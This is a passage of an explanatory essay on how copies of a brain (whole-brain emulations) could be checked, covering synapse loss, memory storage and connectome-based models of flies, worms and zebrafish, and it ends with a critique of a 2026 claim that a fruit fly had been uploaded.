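Suppose first that the scan misses synapses at random. A neuron with 10,000 synapses loses about 100, give or take 10. Many pairs of neurons connect through more than one synapse. The chance of losing every synapse between two neurons is 1 in 100 if they share one, 1 in 10,000 if they share two and 1 in a million if they share three. Some evidence suggests that neurons tolerate even heavier losses. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to lines at the same angles. But a preference for certain angles is much simpler than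 a memory, and many inputs may contribute to it.

If the misses are clustered, the same trillion synapses could be every synapse on 100 million neurons. One split near the start of an axon can remove all the connections beyond it, and a damaged block of tissue can remove a whole group of cells that worked together. If those cells held the memory of the summer in Lisbon, the copy would lack it even with 99% of the brain's synapses intact.

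Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite the connectome of a fruit fly larva, where proofreading suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. In a person's copy, they argue, such omissions could "erase or distort existing memories" and appear as retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. The copy might talk normally and learn new things but have no access to part of her past. A distorted memory would be worse, because the copy could be confident about it. Questions about private memories might expose both faults.

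Before the copy runs, a checker can look for missing synapses by having experts re-examine a random sample of the tissue. If they check 1,000 synapses and the scan missed 1% overall, their estimate of the miss rate would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That is precise enough for the overall rate, but the sample would be nearly useless for finding clusters of missing synapses. If the scan had lost a region holding 0.1% of all synapses, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 came from it, and a single miss there would look like any other. Checkers need a separate sample from each region, with larger samples from the regions that matter most for memory.

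### Where memories are

Even a perfect wiring map would fail if memories depended on something other than wiring. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, write that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

The broader claim that long-term memory doesn't need continuing brain activity has better evidence. In some operations, surgeons cool patients and stop their circulation until the brain falls electrically silent, and the patients' long-term memories survive. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them around the time of training, but they don't affect recall when given six or more days later. Long-term memories must therefore be stored in something fairly stable, or a scan of dead tissue could not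 recover them.

Synapses may be less stable than memories. *Ученые поставили под сомнение одну из главных теорий памяти* (Баюшкина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes mice that scientists at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology put into artificial hibernation. More than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared, yet the mice still remembered what they had learned. The surviving synapses may have been enough, or the memory may also have existed elsewhere in the brain. Some finer structure may also have preserved the pattern and guided the synapses' return. If so, a laboratory would have to scan that structure too.

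Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received survey responses from 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 of whom were listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included its biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

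These answers are more compatible than they seem, because some of the doubt is about translating the memory rather than whether it is there. When asked what else might be needed to read the memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. An emulation wouldn't need a translation, since the copy would use the synapses as the original did, but it would need far more of them to be right than decoding a single memory would.

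The survey also asked for odds, assuming that a laboratory had preserved an animal's brain successfully with the prize-winning method.

| What might be possible in theory | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using activity recordings only from other animals of the species | 40% |
| The same, with detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

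The answers behind the first median clustered around 10% and 75%. Memory researchers gave lower odds than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but with so few of them the difference could be due to chance. Only 12.1% of the memory researchers the team reached and 7.3% of the conference group replied, so the sample may not represent either field. The question was also about an ideally preserved brain, and a person who dies in hospital is unlikely to be preserved that well. Still, the rise from 40% to 62% suggests that recording from the woman's brain while she was alive would be worth the effort.

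People who preserve brains are more confident in the wiring. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners to a survey, and 22 responded. They used the same statement about connections, and 17 of the 21 who gave a standard answer agreed with it. They also asked which measurements would make respondents more than 95% confident that the information critical for identity and most long-term memories had survived. Traceable wiring was enough for 81%, but 19% said that no such measurement would convince them. Practitioners have committed their careers to preservation, so their optimism is weak evidence. One respondent asked for better evidence, from experiments showing that preserved wiring goes with preserved memory in mammals.

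### The case against structure

Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that structure is enough. Helene Schmidt, who maps the hippocampus at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, said on the *Brain Inspired* panel that if astrocytes adjust how synapses work, synapse sizes won't be enough, and nobody knows whether the astrocytes' influence is visible in their shape. Other panellists mentioned the missing biophysics of individual neurons, and that one wiring diagram might produce several patterns of activity, which is a problem for whoever builds the model.

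The natural reply to the sceptics is that astrocytes, receptors and ion channels are also structures, which good fixation should preserve. On this view, the sceptics have shown that a wiring diagram alone leaves out too much, but not that the information is missing from a dead brain. One panellist added that researchers can already work out from synapses alone which part of a scene some visual neurons respond to. Michał Januszewski of Google Research complained that people could list potential problems endlessly and asked why nobody just tried.

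The reply is convincing about what a preserved brain could contain, but it is less help with an actual scan. A scan records only what the laboratory stained, labelled and resolved, and cutting the tissue destroys the rest. A cautious laboratory would keep the raw images, and perhaps some uncut tissue, in case a detail it ignored turns out to matter.

### Reading a memory without knowing the answer

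The strongest available test is to read a specific memory from a map of synapses without knowing what the animal learned. Kenneth Hayworth runs Aspirational Neuroscience, a group of neuroscientists that offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Its sister organisation, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019), had planned four prizes of $25,000 a year for research towards this goal.

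Schmidt proposed training 10 or 20 mice to visit the stations of an obstacle course, such as a bridge, some stairs and a treadmill, in a different order for each mouse. The laboratory would then map the relevant part of each brain, and analysts would predict the order from the map. Five stations can be visited in 120 orders, so a random guess for one mouse would be right less than 1% of the time. Another panellist would start with a simple maze in which each mouse learns to turn left or right. A random guess would be right half the time, but ten correct guesses in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

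Birdsong may be easier because there is already a theory to test. A male zebra finch learns one song. According to the theory, neurons in a region called HVC fire in a fixed chain that keeps time, and their connections to a motor region determine the sound at each moment. If this is right, a map should show how many syllables the song has and how long each one lasts. In Januszewski's ideal version, a program would turn the microscope images into an audio file of the song. One panellist wanted the harder test of finding several songs in the same bird, because telling an animal's memories apart is more impressive than detecting that it has learned something.

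Nobody had done any of this when the panel met in late 2025. The closest work is a study by Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues that mapped the synapses of a memory trace in the mouse hippocampus, discussed in the Carboncopies Foundation journal club *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025). Mapping a trace is different from predicting what an animal knows. All five panellists expected the first real decoding within about five years, while the host, Paul Middlebrooks, guessed it would take more than 30.

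A success would show that the whole process, from fixation to finished map, had preserved at least one memory in a readable form, but not that it preserves every kind. A finch practises its song over and over, whereas the woman lived through her summer in Lisbon only once, so her memory may have left a much fainter trace. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the tissue, the map or the theory of how the memory works.

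Once a team can decode a memory, it could use the same animals to set the error budget, meaning how many synapses a scan can miss before that kind of memory becomes unreadable. Technicians would delete 1% of the synapses from a map, then 5%, then 10%, scattered in some trials and clustered in others. The analysts would repeat their predictions after each deletion to find the point at which they fail.

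## Checking that the model runs as the brain ran

Even a complete map of the woman's synapses doesn't run by itself. Programmers must write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and those equations contain numbers that aren't in the map. If the numbers are wrong, the copy could have the trace of the Lisbon summer and still be unable to recall that summer.

### From a map to a running model

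One of the simplest recipes comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's central brain into a running model of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire rule. If $v$ is a neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input currently reaching it through its synapses, then

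$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts. If it climbs to −45, the neuron fires and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes $g$ in each neuron downstream by

$$w = \pm\, n \times W$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses between the two cells and $W$ is the strength of one synapse.

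The wiring diagram supplies only $n$. The sign, plus for excitation or minus for inhibition, comes from software that predicts which transmitter each neuron releases. The voltages and time constants ($T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5) come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons, and are the same for every cell in the model. The team had to choose $W$ themselves and set it at 0.275 millivolts. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs about 160 such inputs at once to fire. If $W$ were twice as large, 80 would be enough.

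Human neurons vary much more than this model allows, and a detailed model of one cell can have dozens of unknown values. Builders can take these values from other brains, as Shiu and colleagues mostly did. They can also adjust the values until the model performs some task or reproduces recordings of the original brain.

### The same wiring, different behaviour

Wrong values can change what a circuit does even when every connection is right. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each passes on 80% of the activity it receives. After ten passes, a signal fades to 11% of its original size. If each neuron passed on 105% instead, the connectome would look the same, but the signal would grow to 163% of its original size after ten passes and keep growing.

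Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stood in for a mapped brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how easily each becomes active and how steeply it responds to input. A training program adjusted the student's neurons until they reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, as if an experimenter had recorded only those. The researchers then checked whether the student's other neurons also behaved like the teacher's.

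The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* tested several teacher networks, two of which had wiring from real connectomes: the circuit that drives movement in a fly larva, and the one that tracks which way an adult fly is heading. It reports that wiring often doesn't determine how a network behaves, even when the network must also perform a particular task. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. A student network that had the recordings but not the wiring could not reproduce the activity of the unrecorded neurons, so the wiring provides information that the recordings lack.

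The number of neurons someone must record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall together, recording one of them reveals what the rest are doing. This is encouraging for large brains, where nobody can record more than a tiny share of the cells. Researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons are most worth recording. But nobody knows how many independent patterns a human brain has, and a recording session captures only those that occur during it. If the woman never thought about Lisbon while the electrodes were in, the recordings might reveal little about how the cells behind that memory behave. The student also used the right kind of equations and lacked only the right numbers, while a model of a real brain might be missing a whole mechanism.

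The fly's visual system shows the same ambiguity in a real circuit. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties, which reduced the unknown values to 734. They found those values by training the model to judge motion in video clips, without recordings from flies, and repeated the training to get 50 models.

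In living flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. T4c did the same in some of the models, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The downward group's error was therefore only about 0.4% higher than the upward group's. A recording from T4c would have been enough to reject the downward models, and the remaining models would also have had the right responses in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

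### How far wiring predicts activity

Despite this ambiguity, Lappalainen and colleagues' models agreed broadly but not completely with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The ten best models, taken together, were right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors. However, one modeled cell type, Tm4, responded to brief flashes in the wrong direction.

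Each neuron connects to relatively few others, which helped the models by leaving fewer connection strengths to guess. Lappalainen and colleagues note that connections are sparse across species and brain regions, so this should help with a person's brain too. When the team built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits and tried to recover their activity from wiring alone, the typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 if 80% did. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. It also helped that the team knew what task the circuit performs. When they used the full wiring but random cell properties, the models still got most light and dark preferences right but did poorly on the direction of motion. Nobody could specify an equivalent task for the part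 of the woman's brain that stores her memory of the summer in Lisbon.

Predictions from wiring did much worse in the worm *C. elegans*, although its connectome is the oldest and best studied. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording activity in the rest of the head. They used optogenetics, which genetically alters neurons so that light switches them on or off. They tested 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

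The team then ran the same experiment on a model built from the worm's wiring. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes fitted the measurements worse than assigning every pair the average response would have. The fit improved when a program chose the best strength and sign for every known connection, but it remained poor.

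Part of the trouble is that worm neurons also communicate outside synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals properly, three of the strongest responses shrank or vanished, and the wiring predicted activity somewhat better than in normal worms. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way. Drifting chemicals may matter less over the longer distances of a human brain, but human neurons release them too, and a standard wiring map omits them. The worms were immobilised and carried genes that made them sluggish, so their signalling may not have been entirely normal.

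### What the fly model's 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of their model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions are about whether a neuron responds to a taste or touch, or whether switching it on or off affects feeding. They aren't about exact firing rates, which the team thinks are unlikely to be accurate. The 91% figure dates from before people attached a virtual body to the model.

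A large share of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would fire MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. The team then used light to activate the same cells in living flies.

| | Flies extended their mouthparts | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
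| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most cell types have nothing to do with feeding, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The model also missed 4 of the 14 types that did cause extension. Without the screen, its accuracy falls to 84%.

Two other results are more impressive than the percentage. With the real connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons fired MN9 every time, but when the team shuffled the strengths at random, it did so in only 1 of 100 simulations. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. As the model had predicted, activating them in living flies made the flies less likely to extend their mouthparts to weak sugar, though not to strong sugar.

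The model was wrong about an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, probably because all the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so a neuron that works by quieting an active one has nothing to quiet. It was also wrong about another type, Usnea, which seems to depend on the same sort of drifting chemicals that caused trouble in the worm.

The experiments used different flies from the one whose brain was mapped. The results are therefore evidence that the model works like a fly's brain, at least for feeding and grooming, but they don't show whether it works like that particular fly's brain. Verifying a copy of the woman would require evidence both that it works like a human brain and that it works like hers.

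### Averages and forecasts

Matching average activity is the easiest test for a bad model to pass. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues built two artificial circuits, each with two areas, A and B, of 250 neurons each. In one circuit, signals travel only from A to B, while in the other they also travel back. The team tuned the circuits so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both. A model could therefore match those averages and still have the wrong circuit.

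A held-out test is harder, because the model must predict activity that the builders didn't use to fit it. The most ambitious one, *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), covers nearly a whole brain. It uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish as it watched moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. A program receives either the last few seconds or the last few minutes of activity and must forecast about the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Its score is the average size of its errors.

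In the first results, most programs beat simple guesses, but not always by much. One such guess was that each neuron would respond to a scene as it had on average before. With only a few seconds of history, only 53 of 120 runs beat that guess at the far end of the forecast. With several minutes of history, a program that predicted each neuron only from its own past activity did about as well as programs that could also use the rest of the brain. A program can therefore score well without representing any connections between neurons, so a good score alone is weak evidence that the program emulates the brain.

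The scoring can also favor unrealistic forecasts. When a brain could go several ways, the safest forecast falls between them, even if no real brain would follow that course. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures of how realistic the predicted activity is, and using programs that generate several possible futures. They point out that nobody knows the best achievable score, because some of the fish's activity is random. Recording the same fish twice under the same conditions would give a rough estimate, much as repeating a questionnaire does for a person. The team is also mapping this fish's synapses, which should show whether adding the wiring improves the forecasts.

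Other recent work suggests that some forecasts of neural activity need surprisingly little of the wiring. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* reports that a simplified summary of cortical wiring explained 68% of the variation in how similar neurons' activity was, while the full connectome explained only 56% in a comparably simple model. If a summary that discards most of the fine detail predicts better, then accurate prediction can't show whether a copy has the fine detail right, and that detail may hold much of what was specific to the woman. Benchmarks that reward transfer from one animal to another, such as *BrainWideBench*, which uses recordings across many brain regions, have a similar limit, because what transfers is mostly what the animals share.

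Researchers also differ in how strictly they make a model follow the map. In the fly models, neurons connect only where the connectome has synapses. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes networks based on mouse cortex in which recorded activity sets the starting connection strengths, and the cells' positions and wiring guide later training. Such a network may learn well and still end up with connections that differ from the mouse's. A checker should compare the finished model with the map, because training may have changed connections that the scan recorded correctly.

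### Switching neurons on and off

A perturbation test is stronger than a forecast because it puts the brain into states it wouldn't have entered on its own. If a model has learned only that two areas tend to be active together, it has no basis for predicting what happens when someone silences one of them.

Sourmpis and colleagues tested this by fitting two kinds of model to recordings from their artificial circuits. One was a generic network in which any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The other included some basic biology. Its neurons fired spikes, each neuron either excited or inhibited all its targets, and inhibitory neurons connected only to cells in their own area. The team trained both kinds on 1,000 trials, in about half of which the circuit responded to a stimulus. They then compared the models with the circuits on new trials, and again after activating or silencing area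 B. In the table, a lower error means that the model's activity in area A was closer to the circuit's.

| Circuit and model | Error on ordinary new trials | Error when area B is disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| A to B only, generic model | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| A to B only, biological model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Both directions, generic model | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Both directions, biological model | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The generic model did slightly better than the biological model on the held-out test but far worse on the perturbation test, so the held-out test alone would have favored the model that predicted the effects of perturbations less accurately. The generic model's prediction of how often the circuit would respond was off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the biological model, though the generic model's errors varied widely from one trained network to the next.

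The pattern held in mice, but the difference was smaller. The mice had learned to lick a spout after a touch on a whisker. The team fitted models to 1,500 neurons from six areas of cortex and predicted how silencing each area would change the chance of a lick. The generic model again did better on ordinary trials, but its predictions for silencing were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the biological model. An error of 16 points is still large. A friend would probably notice if someone's answers changed that much when a small part of their brain was silenced.

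Most of the improvement came from the rules about which cells excite, which inhibit and how far inhibition reaches. Making the neurons spike brought no clear benefit. Spikes may still matter, because the experimenters silenced whole areas by activating their inhibitory cells, and the effects of such a broad disturbance may not depend on exact spike timing. A perturbation test mainly checks the mechanisms that the perturbation engages. To check whether the woman's copy responds correctly to a drug, for example, testers would need to perturb the chemistry the drug acts on.

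Researchers have begun to use the worm atlas in this way. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. Its builders stimulated each neuron in the model in turn and compared the resulting map with the one that Randi and colleagues measured. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the model moves like a worm.

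Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters and that the field needs data from targeted perturbations. A laboratory can't perturb the woman's brain after slicing it, so someone must do this and record the responses while she is alive, then withhold part of the data from the people who build the copy. Optogenetics would require genetically altering her neurons. Magnetic pulses through the skull are gentler, but they affect so many neurons at once that quite different models might predict the same response.

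### Trials with a known answer

A method for building copies can also be tested on simulated tissue. The 2008 roadmap proposed virtual slices, known as phantom datasets, which would test only the scan. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* extends the idea to the running model. The organisers grow a circuit in software, give it a task and generate the data a laboratory would have collected from it, such as electron microscope images and electrode recordings. Entrants receive only these data and must build a working model of the circuit from them.

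The organisers then compare the model with the original. According to Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, the most important question is whether the rebuilt circuit still does its job when given the same test inputs. For a second score, the organisers compare the wiring and list every change needed to make the two circuits identical. Entrants can therefore find out exactly where their method went wrong, which nobody can do with a real brain.

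One of the practice circuits has only seven neurons, and its output fires when exactly one of its two inputs fires. A simpler circuit that fires whenever it receives any input would give the right answer for three of the four possible input combinations, so a behavioural test that left out the case with both inputs active would not tell the two circuits apart. A tester can try all four combinations here, but nobody could try every situation that a human brain might meet.

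The challenge's website describes three practice circuits whose design is public, but Carboncopies' *Challenge Level 1* lists the data for the first real round as still in preparation and leaves the sample size and image resolution blank. That round will be easy by biological standards. The tissue will contain very few neurons, of two easily distinguished types, with no blood vessels or supporting cells between them. Each neuron will have only a cell body and an axon, and no pair will share more than one synapse.

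Later rounds should be more realistic, but virtual tissue can contain only what its designers thought to include. The organisers say some of their assumptions about how neurons represent information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. If nobody in 1990 had known that worm neurons signal outside synapses, virtual worm tissue from that year would have lacked such signals, and a method that ignored them could have scored perfectly. Experiments by Sourmpis and colleagues give some idea of how much performance can drop on real brains. The same approach was off by 7 percentage points on artificial circuits and by 16 in mice, although the two tasks were not equally hard.

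Failure is easier to interpret, because a method that can't rebuild a simple circuit from clean, complete data has little chance with the woman's brain. Virtual tissue is therefore a good, inexpensive way to rule out methods before anyone tries them on an animal.

### Errors from the computer

A model with the right equations can still give wrong results because of how the computer solves them. Most simulators move time forward in small steps, and steps that are too long distort the result. In the fly model, the input from a spike fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so 13.5% of it should remain after 10 milliseconds. The simplest method of solving the equation subtracts a fixed share of the remaining input at each step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, this leaves 13.3%, which is nearly right. With steps of 1 millisecond, it leaves 10.7%, about a fifth less than it should.

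Long time steps can also create false synchrony. Suppose two of the woman's neurons fired 0.4 milliseconds apart. A simulator that registers spikes only once per millisecond may record both at the same instant. A third neuron that responds only to simultaneous inputs would then fire when it shouldn't, and its spike would also be recorded at the next time step. Across a large network, this can produce rhythms that come from the simulator, not the brain. A doctor studying epilepsy, in which too many neurons fire together, could mistake such a rhythm for the illness.

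Shortening the time step should expose such errors, but in a chaotic network even a rounding error eventually changes when individual neurons fire. So a checker should compare exact spike times only in single neurons or over the first few milliseconds. For longer runs, the checker should compare overall measures, such as how often neurons fire and how often they fire together, across many runs at each step length. If these measures keep changing as the step gets shorter, the step is still too long.

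### Certifying the parts

Nearly all tests of a finished copy involve running it, possibly thousands of times, in versions that are damaged or badly tuned. If a running copy has experience, each trial might create someone who is confused or in pain, and then end their existence. Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a way to avoid this in *Faithful simulation*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He considers asking a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run it safely. He doesn't want the AI to check its method by running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each, since this could amount to creating and killing millions of people. He would prefer that it certify the models of individual neurons and synapses, and of circuits up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns, and infer from these that the whole brain will be faithful.

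Yudkowsky also identifies the main weakness of this plan. Small errors in the same direction add up across the parts of a brain, just as they do over time. If every simulated synapse releases slightly too much serotonin, the copy could have a different personality.

Feedback can make this worse. Suppose that each time activity travels around a network, a fraction $f$ of it returns. An input then grows to

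$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its original size. With $f = 0.95$, the network amplifies its input 20 times. If every synapse is 1% too strong, $f$ rises to 0.9595 and the amplification to 24.7. A 1% error in the parts has become a 23% error in the whole, and a test of one synapse would almost certainly have missed it.

Testers could catch this error by pooling their results. If each measurement of a synapse is uncertain by 10%, a bias of 1% can't be seen in any one of them. Averaged over 10,000 synapses, the uncertainty falls to 0.1%, and the bias is obvious. So certification should require that errors be small and that they average out to nearly zero. But the overall average could be zero if excitatory synapses were too strong and inhibitory ones equally too weak, which would be even more dangerous. Testers would therefore need separate averages for each cell type, brain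 region and chemical signal. To know which averages matter, they would have to understand something about how the whole brain works, which certifying the parts was meant to make unnecessary.

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano suggests instead that a model is adequate if an equally capable judge, looking only at inputs and outputs, finds it hard to tell the model from the real system. Such a judge could notice a shift in personality without knowing which synapses caused it. For a whole brain, though, the judge would need outputs from a running copy, which brings back the problem Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

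The animal evidence gives some support to both sides. Shiu and colleagues used one crude rule for every neuron and still predicted which cells make a fly feed, so some behaviour of the whole brain follows from simple neuron models and accurate wiring. But a test on isolated tissue can't include signals from outside it. In the worm, a neuron with hardly any connections affected cells across the head, and a certificate for a small circuit might have left that neuron out.

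Researchers could test pieces of increasing size, using the errors they measure in one column to predict the errors in two, and then using the errors in two to predict those in ten. If the predictions held each time, researchers would have evidence for extending them to a larger piece. If the errors grew faster than predicted, the tests of single columns would have missed something that happens between columns. At some unknown size, though, the piece itself might begin to have experience.

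The worm would be a good test of the inference. Researchers could certify a model of each of its 302 neurons separately, join the models according to the connectome, and compare the result with the atlas of how real worm neurons affect one another. The model that did so badly against the atlas was not a fair test, because its builders had estimated the cells' properties instead of measuring them. If a worm model built from certified parts also failed, there would be little reason to trust the method with a person. If it passed, researchers would still have to show that the method works for a human brain, which has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

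## The claimed upload of a fruit fly in 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems of San Francisco released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking through a sandpit towards slices of banana. The fly stopped to groom dust off itself, walked on and began to eat, while dots representing its brain activity flickered beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal". The claim reached millions of people, and a company offering copies of people could one day use a similar video to support its own claim.

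### How the virtual fly works

Two days after Andregg's post, the company explained its method in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates neurons that sense touch on the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
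3. The program reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons. Most are descending neurons, which in a living fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. One type sets forward speed, two types steer, and another triggers grooming. A motor neuron triggers feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into movements and run the body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

A real fly takes about 11 steps a second, so at that pace the brain and body would exchange information about six times per step. Eon admits that this rate of exchange may be too slow for some behaviours.

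Other researchers had already built most of the parts. The brain model is the one by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints that a Swiss laboratory built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon connected the two but, as of March, had not released the code for that connection, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

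In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. Eon's brain model has none of these neurons, so NeuroMechFly's controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the steps instead. The flickering dots are also misleading. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, they show the separate visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, whose effect on the fly's behaviour Eon itself calls somewhat "decorative".

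### Where 91% and 95% came from

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour, couldn't work out what this meant (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026), and Eon's write-up doesn't explain it. The number matches the score that Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024 for their brain model, which had no body, so it doesn't measure how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

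The other figure comes from Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, who wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a passage that Human Progress reproduced. Futurism then reported it as the accuracy of predicting the motor behaviour "of the simulated fly", although the 2024 study had no simulated fly. The 2024 paper doesn't state a figure of 95%. The most likely source is the screen of cell types in the feeding region, where the model was right 95% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time.

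Eon could measure the virtual fly's accuracy by filming real flies in a similar sandpit and comparing how often the virtual and real flies stop to groom, how directly they approach food and how long they eat. It could then check whether the virtual fly differs from real flies more than they differ from one another.

### Eon's case and the replies

Eon's strongest evidence is that the path from the taste of sugar to the neuron that moves the mouthparts came from the wiring, without anyone programming it. Andregg was impressed that so much could follow from the wiring and one simple rule for every neuron. His view is reasonable for feeding, because the sugar response almost always disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths.

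The company defends using a small set of descending neurons by comparing them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Someone who knows the positions of these controls can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting where the fly will go. But the simulated body controls some of its own movement, like a car that keeps itself in lane, so its behavior is a poor test of whether the brain was copied well.

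The write-up is far more cautious than the announcement. It says that the model leaves out hunger, arousal, hormones and learning, that the team chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, and that the result isn't proof that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour. Andregg had also acknowledged that the fly can't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped.

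Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their fly navigating in a similar way without any connectome, which is some evidence for this claim. Carboncopies adds that the body's controllers can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step, and that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. These arguments show that viewers couldn't tell from the video what the brain model contributed, though it may have contributed something.

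Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University overstated the model's limitations when he told The Verge that it lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. It includes estimates of both, inferred from images and synapse counts rather than measured. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointed out that the simulated fly does not fly, and asked for clearly defined measures and comparisons with real data.

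After hearing the criticism, Andregg told The Verge that he stood by his claim. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said, and he described different levels of upload. Preserving Hope replies that by this reasoning the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, and so is any model that uses anatomical data.

Andregg is right that success can come in degrees, and the 2008 roadmap sets out several levels of it. But each level has a requirement that a model can fail. Eon's fly doesn't show the substantial range of normal activity that level 3 requires, and nobody could test it for level 5, because there is no record of how the fly whose brain was mapped behaved. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu was more modest than his chief executive. He said that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he would prefer to call it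 a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a lifelike walk can prove little. They connected the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body.

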